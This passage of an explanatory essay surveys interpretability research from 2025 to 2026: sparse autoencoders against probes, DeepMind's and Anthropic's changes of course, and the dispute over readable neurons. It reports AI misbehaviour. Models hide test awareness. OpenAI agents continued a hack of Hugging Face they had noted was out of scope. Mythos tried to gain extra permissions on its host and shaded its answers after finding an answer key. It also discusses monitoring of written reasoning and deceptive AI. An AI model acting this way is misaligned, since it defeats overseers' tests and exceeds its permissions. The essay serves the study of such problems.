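Sparse autoencoders did worse in practical work. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison with linear probes. A linear probe learns a weight for each activation from labelled examples, then flags an input if the weighted sum of its activations is high. The researchers used both methods to detect users' harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2, a DeepMind model with 9 billion weights. The team expected a detector built from a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar prompts better, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the examples.

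The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts wrapped a harmful request in a type of jailbreak (text meant to get round a model's refusals) that was absent from the training set. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. A detector using a single feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information, since a probe trained on its reconstructed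 activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the originals.

The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. One feature had revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have identified them by question marks alone. The team removed such clues before training the probe, so the probe benefited from the autoencoder. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover such clues too. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong, simple method for comparison.

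This evidence is more about detection than explanation. A probe can flag a harmful request without showing what the model does with it, and someone has to know what to look for before they can label its training examples. Autoencoders can find things nobody thought to look for, as the question marks show.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also cast doubt on the explanations. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained autoencoders to find features in both versions, then had another AI model describe 100 sampled features from each autoencoder. A description scored well if the AI model could use it to tell which words activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger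 models, descriptions of features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell close to chance in a control where each word reached the model as fresh random noise.

A random network cannot name a capital, but different words still produce different activations in it. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is accurately described as "responds to the word river". Features that are easy to describe score well, whether or not the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't capture. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts would, while in the random models they still responded to only one word or a few. The study discredits a popular way of grading autoencoders, but it does little to weaken the evidence for the Dallas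 circuit, because a random model has no correct answer for a swap to change.

Researchers rarely know which features a model has, so it is difficult to grade methods for finding them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

### DeepMind's change of course

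After the 2025 tests, Google DeepMind's team cut back its work on autoencoders, and by the end of the year it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that it had spent much of 2024 getting autoencoders to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a task on current models that measures progress towards solving it, and tries the simplest method first.

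The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers computed a "steering vector" for test awareness from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted this vector while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this crude vector.

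Here researchers partly controlled a behaviour they could not explain. The 8% may not be what users would have seen, because the subtraction may have left some test awareness in place or disturbed something else, which DeepMind's team calls a core difficulty of such experiments.

Anthropic has kept more of the original ambition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary prose. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to rebuild the activations from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But the language model that writes the descriptions is also a black box, and Astral Codex Ten warns that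 such models tend to guess when they do not have the answer.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which looks for patterns of activations that make the model more likely to say a given word, averaged over many contexts. When researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens detected "France", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude answered "yuan". Yet the patterns that the lens can detect account for only 6–7% of how the model typically represents a concept, so the lens misses most of what the model computes about France.

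### Whether safety needs an explanation

If a crude vector can correct a safety test, safety may not require anyone to explain the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, has long criticised mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's neurons and circuits. Meteorologists, by comparison, forecast the weather without tracing every molecule. The essay's central argument is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have used a far smaller model. What the paragraph leaves out will mostly be unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

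Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that led to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to handle one task in a 70-billion-weight model, but those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty and strengthening or weakening those patterns directly.

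The size argument is convincing against explaining a whole model, but less so against explaining one answer, because researchers can trace how a model gets from Dallas to Austin without accounting for every weight. The recommended alternative also involves reading and changing activations, so Hendrycks and Amodei both want researchers to look inside models but disagree about how much detail is useful. The later Sonnet 4.5 result favours Hendrycks on the question of detail. But an engineer who strengthens a pattern for honesty has to know that it still represents honesty in unusual cases, and the essay raises the same difficulty against circuits.

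Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, reached a partly similar view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He used to accept the argument that a deceptive model could tell testers what they wanted to hear, but that faking its internal activations would be much harder. He now thinks that people who argue this way judge the flaws of behaviour tests more harshly than those of interpretability. Because of superposition and imperfect reconstruction, a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot be confident that there is none. Nanda doubts that either approach, without a breakthrough, will become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. His rough idea of "highly reliable" is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

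He therefore wants several imperfect safeguards. Developers could have another model read a system's written reasoning, set up situations that tempt it to misbehave, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability is worth adding if it misses different cases from the other safeguards. Two detectors that each miss 20% of cases will together miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if both miss the same cases.

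The opposing case starts from the limits of behaviour tests. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is unreliable. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% is an example of a model passing a test for the wrong reason. Behaviour tests can also miss faults that involve no concealment. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Expert testers had felt that something was off, but the problem became clear only when users complained. Goodfire, which sells interpretability research, argues that better tools could have found the cause of the testers' vague impression, but it does not show that any existing tool would have.

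Audits seem to have become harder since then. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", Axios reported. He thought auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. Anthropic has invested heavily in such techniques, but he was also admitting a weakness in its own audits.

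Much of the best evidence about a model's intentions still comes from what it writes while working. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators learned what the agents intended from their written reasoning, not from their weights. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but recommended continuing, partly because other agents were doing the same. Developers may not always have such transcripts. In September, critics objected to design choices in GPT-6 that seemed to make its written reasoning less informative. Astral Codex Ten reported that some people suggested interpretability as a substitute, and that experts in the field replied that it was not good enough yet.

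### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. System cards, the test reports that companies publish with new models, give some idea of its progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's discussion of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in spring 2026, a linear probe found signs of test awareness in the model in 8–17% of cases. Suppressing that awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

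In another test, the model came across an answer key by accident. A tool that turns activations into text described the model as planning to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious. The model did so. This is close to what Amodei hoped for, since the answer alone would have revealed little.

A third investigation examined cases where Mythos tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active in these cases. When they suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to rule out dangerous actions. The labels seem to have been right, but a developer who relied on them and suppressed the features to make the model safer would have made it more dangerous.

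Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so it is hard to say whether such methods detect "most" of them. Researchers do know the number when they plant the faults themselves. In one exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately corrupted a model and several other teams worked out what was wrong with it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, so success at finding them does not show what share of the others would be detected.

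By September 2026 interpretability was catching some things that behaviour tests would probably have missed, usually alongside other methods. That fits the role Nanda gave it in 2025 but falls well short of Anthropic's goal, which the company had at most 15 months left to meet. In his essay, Amodei also predicted, more cautiously, that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2035 at the latest.

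## The dispute over readable neurons, October to December 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had taken a wrong turn before most of these tools existed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his 26,000-word essay, claims that most neurons are readable as they stand, so researchers can study a model directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle it. The argument was unexpected from Cammarata, who had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. While working at OpenAI he had helped to pioneer the study of single neurons, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah found the example that introduced superposition to the field.

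### Cats, cars and dogs

The most famous evidence of tangling came from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's article about the essay.

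In the example Cammarata and Olah found, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second example.

The V shape is weak evidence by itself, because with hindsight one can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The retrained models are better evidence. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. That figure depends on what he calls easy, but he has put the model online for anyone to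 browse.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This tested superposition directly, because the hypothesis implies that a network short of neurons will start to put unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Instead, the smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. Africa (2026), who summarizes the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, also mentions that layers Cammarata forced down to very few neurons seemed to stay readable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons the model already had.

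Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes this to recursive generalization, his term for how a neuron's meanings branch from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it a jumble. Nobody designed the branches, which fits "grown, not built" fairly well, but a researcher who saves copies of the model during training can follow them.

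Enough small steps will connect any two concepts, so "related" could describe any pair. The idea is useful only if researchers could find a neuron that disproves it, such as one that acquired a second meaning with no intermediate step. Cammarata says branching has held up everywhere he has looked.

### What the 90% counts

The essay's best-known number comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in this model can activate strongly in the positive or negative direction, and each direction, called a pole, can do a different job. In preliminary audits, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

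Counting poles makes the model look more readable than counting neurons does. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9²) would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs might be unrelated.

Cammarata warns readers not to rely too heavily on the number, and says he kept it because early reviewers felt lost without one. The number depends on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and these responses might count as the same job or as several. The auditing tool also looked only at the preceding text, so it mistakenly assigned unrelated jobs to the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

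In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The 1.7% from OpenAI and the 90% from the Qwen audits measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that models became cleaner or tools improved. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron in the much older GPT-2, then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations. The Qwen audits checked whether a pole's activations had one main job. A description such as "words about ships" can identify that job correctly but poorly predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. The model, tools, unit and standard all changed between the two studies, and nobody has separated their effects.

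### The tests in November

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire co-written by Cammarata, gave stronger evidence for some of this. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the model's neurons sit in separate groups called experts, and a router chooses which experts to run for each token. Another expert, called the shared expert, always runs.

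In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. Training with roughly 43% less computation would raise the error by the same amount, according to the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 for much older models. So the weak activations matter a little, but the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of the neurons.

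The team then traced which other neurons drive a given neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped its activity into "modes" according to its function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team acknowledged that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

It also tested whether a written description can predict what a neuron does. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage of text. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. If half the passages were random, guessing would score 50%. But random text is an easy comparison. Given only a vague description such as "something to do with Colorado", a judge model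 can tell a passage about Denver from a random web page, but it may do much worse if the other passage is about Utah.

In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones the judge had guessed, token by token, from the neuron's description. The guesses undid 73% of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron's activations were strong.

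This result is stronger evidence than the 95%, because it tests whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model's predictions. Heap and colleagues had shown that even random networks can produce features that are easy to describe, but a random network has no good predictions to damage or repair.

All of the paper's figures for how few neurons matter come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons the model needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size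 in the three other families of ordinary, single-expert models, by amounts ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3.

The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure is so low partly because it leaves out the shared expert. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though only 12% are needed if all of them are ranked together. Another objection is that the router can make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts tokens before those neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens. This result may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

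The study's numbers do not fully support its title. Needing more neurons does not make a model's neurons less readable, and inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of the 90% figure. The numbers do show how much there would be to read. At one description per second, a person would need 79 hours to read about the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token.

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports Cammarata in a different way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it contributes "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron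 fires does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not include cases where a neuron contributes unrelated concepts at different times. They also found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

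Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it occurs in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, because the need for compression is much greater there and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, Cammarata is right about neurons, but researchers still have to disentangle the features in the residual stream, through which neurons communicate.

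### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

The best-known objections came in October, before these tests. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. All three comments appeared in MIT Technology Review's article, according to *Media Monitor*.

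Potts's description is close to Cammarata's own, since the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. The November papers provide measurements for parts of the hunch. They do less to answer Hilton, because his figure and the 90% figure measure different things.

The Qwen estimate covers what individual neurons mean. Hilton's figure is about how much of the model's computation anyone can explain, which also requires knowing how the neurons work together on a particular answer. Someone who could translate 90% of an alphabetical list of the words in a foreign novel might still understand almost none of the novel, because they would know that it contains "dog", "man" and "bites", but not who bites whom. Hilton was also talking about top models, whereas the 90% comes from a much smaller open one.

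The two numbers can be far apart. If a computation used 87 neurons, and researchers had a 90% chance of being able to describe each one but needed all 87 descriptions to follow the computation, they could follow only 0.9⁸⁷, or about 0.01%, of such computations. Hilton did not derive his figure this way, and a good explanation can often leave out minor neurons. Researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a computation they have explained, so 0.01% is better read as "almost nothing" than as a measurement.

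Cammarata could reply that a good dictionary makes the sentences much easier to translate. Some evidence supports this. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce showed that small circuits made of ordinary neurons can reproduce what the model does. Cammarata also accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. He has said that some people took his claims too far, and that his good news has limits and is not a full solution.

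Nanda's objection is easier to test, because readable neurons should help with practical safety work if they change the overall picture. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had in Google DeepMind's tests. Neurons did better at steering a model's behaviour, roughly matching trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. Shone and Dunlap also used them to show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead. The results are useful for a method that needs no extra training, but so far they fit Nanda's assessment better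 than the essay's most enthusiastic reviews, one of which called it a major moment in scientific history.

### Open models and closed ones

The neuron studies cover open models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, so size alone does not seem to be an obstacle. But none of these studies covers Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, the models developers usually have in mind when they say nobody fully understands their systems. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the methods to carry over, but wants them tested on stranger material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers worry most about unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on ordinary text may fail.

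Other methods do work on closed models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method, which describes activations in prose, to three Claude models. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such descriptions help explain a behaviour without showing what any single neuron does.

Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without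 writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team's shift took place over the previous year, so it began well before Cammarata's essay suggested that full understanding might be much closer than people thought.

Goodfire may get a chance to study closed models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome of the dispute. It sells interpretability research, counts Anthropic among its backers, and held talks with OpenAI about a possible sale for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's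 *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during those talks. Sacks had accused Anthropic of profiting from the claim that AI is mysterious, and Goodfire stands to profit from the opposite claim. Outsiders can check either claim, and the 23-model study checked part of Goodfire's within three weeks because the models were open. They could not do the same for a finding about GPT-6 unless OpenAI gave them access.
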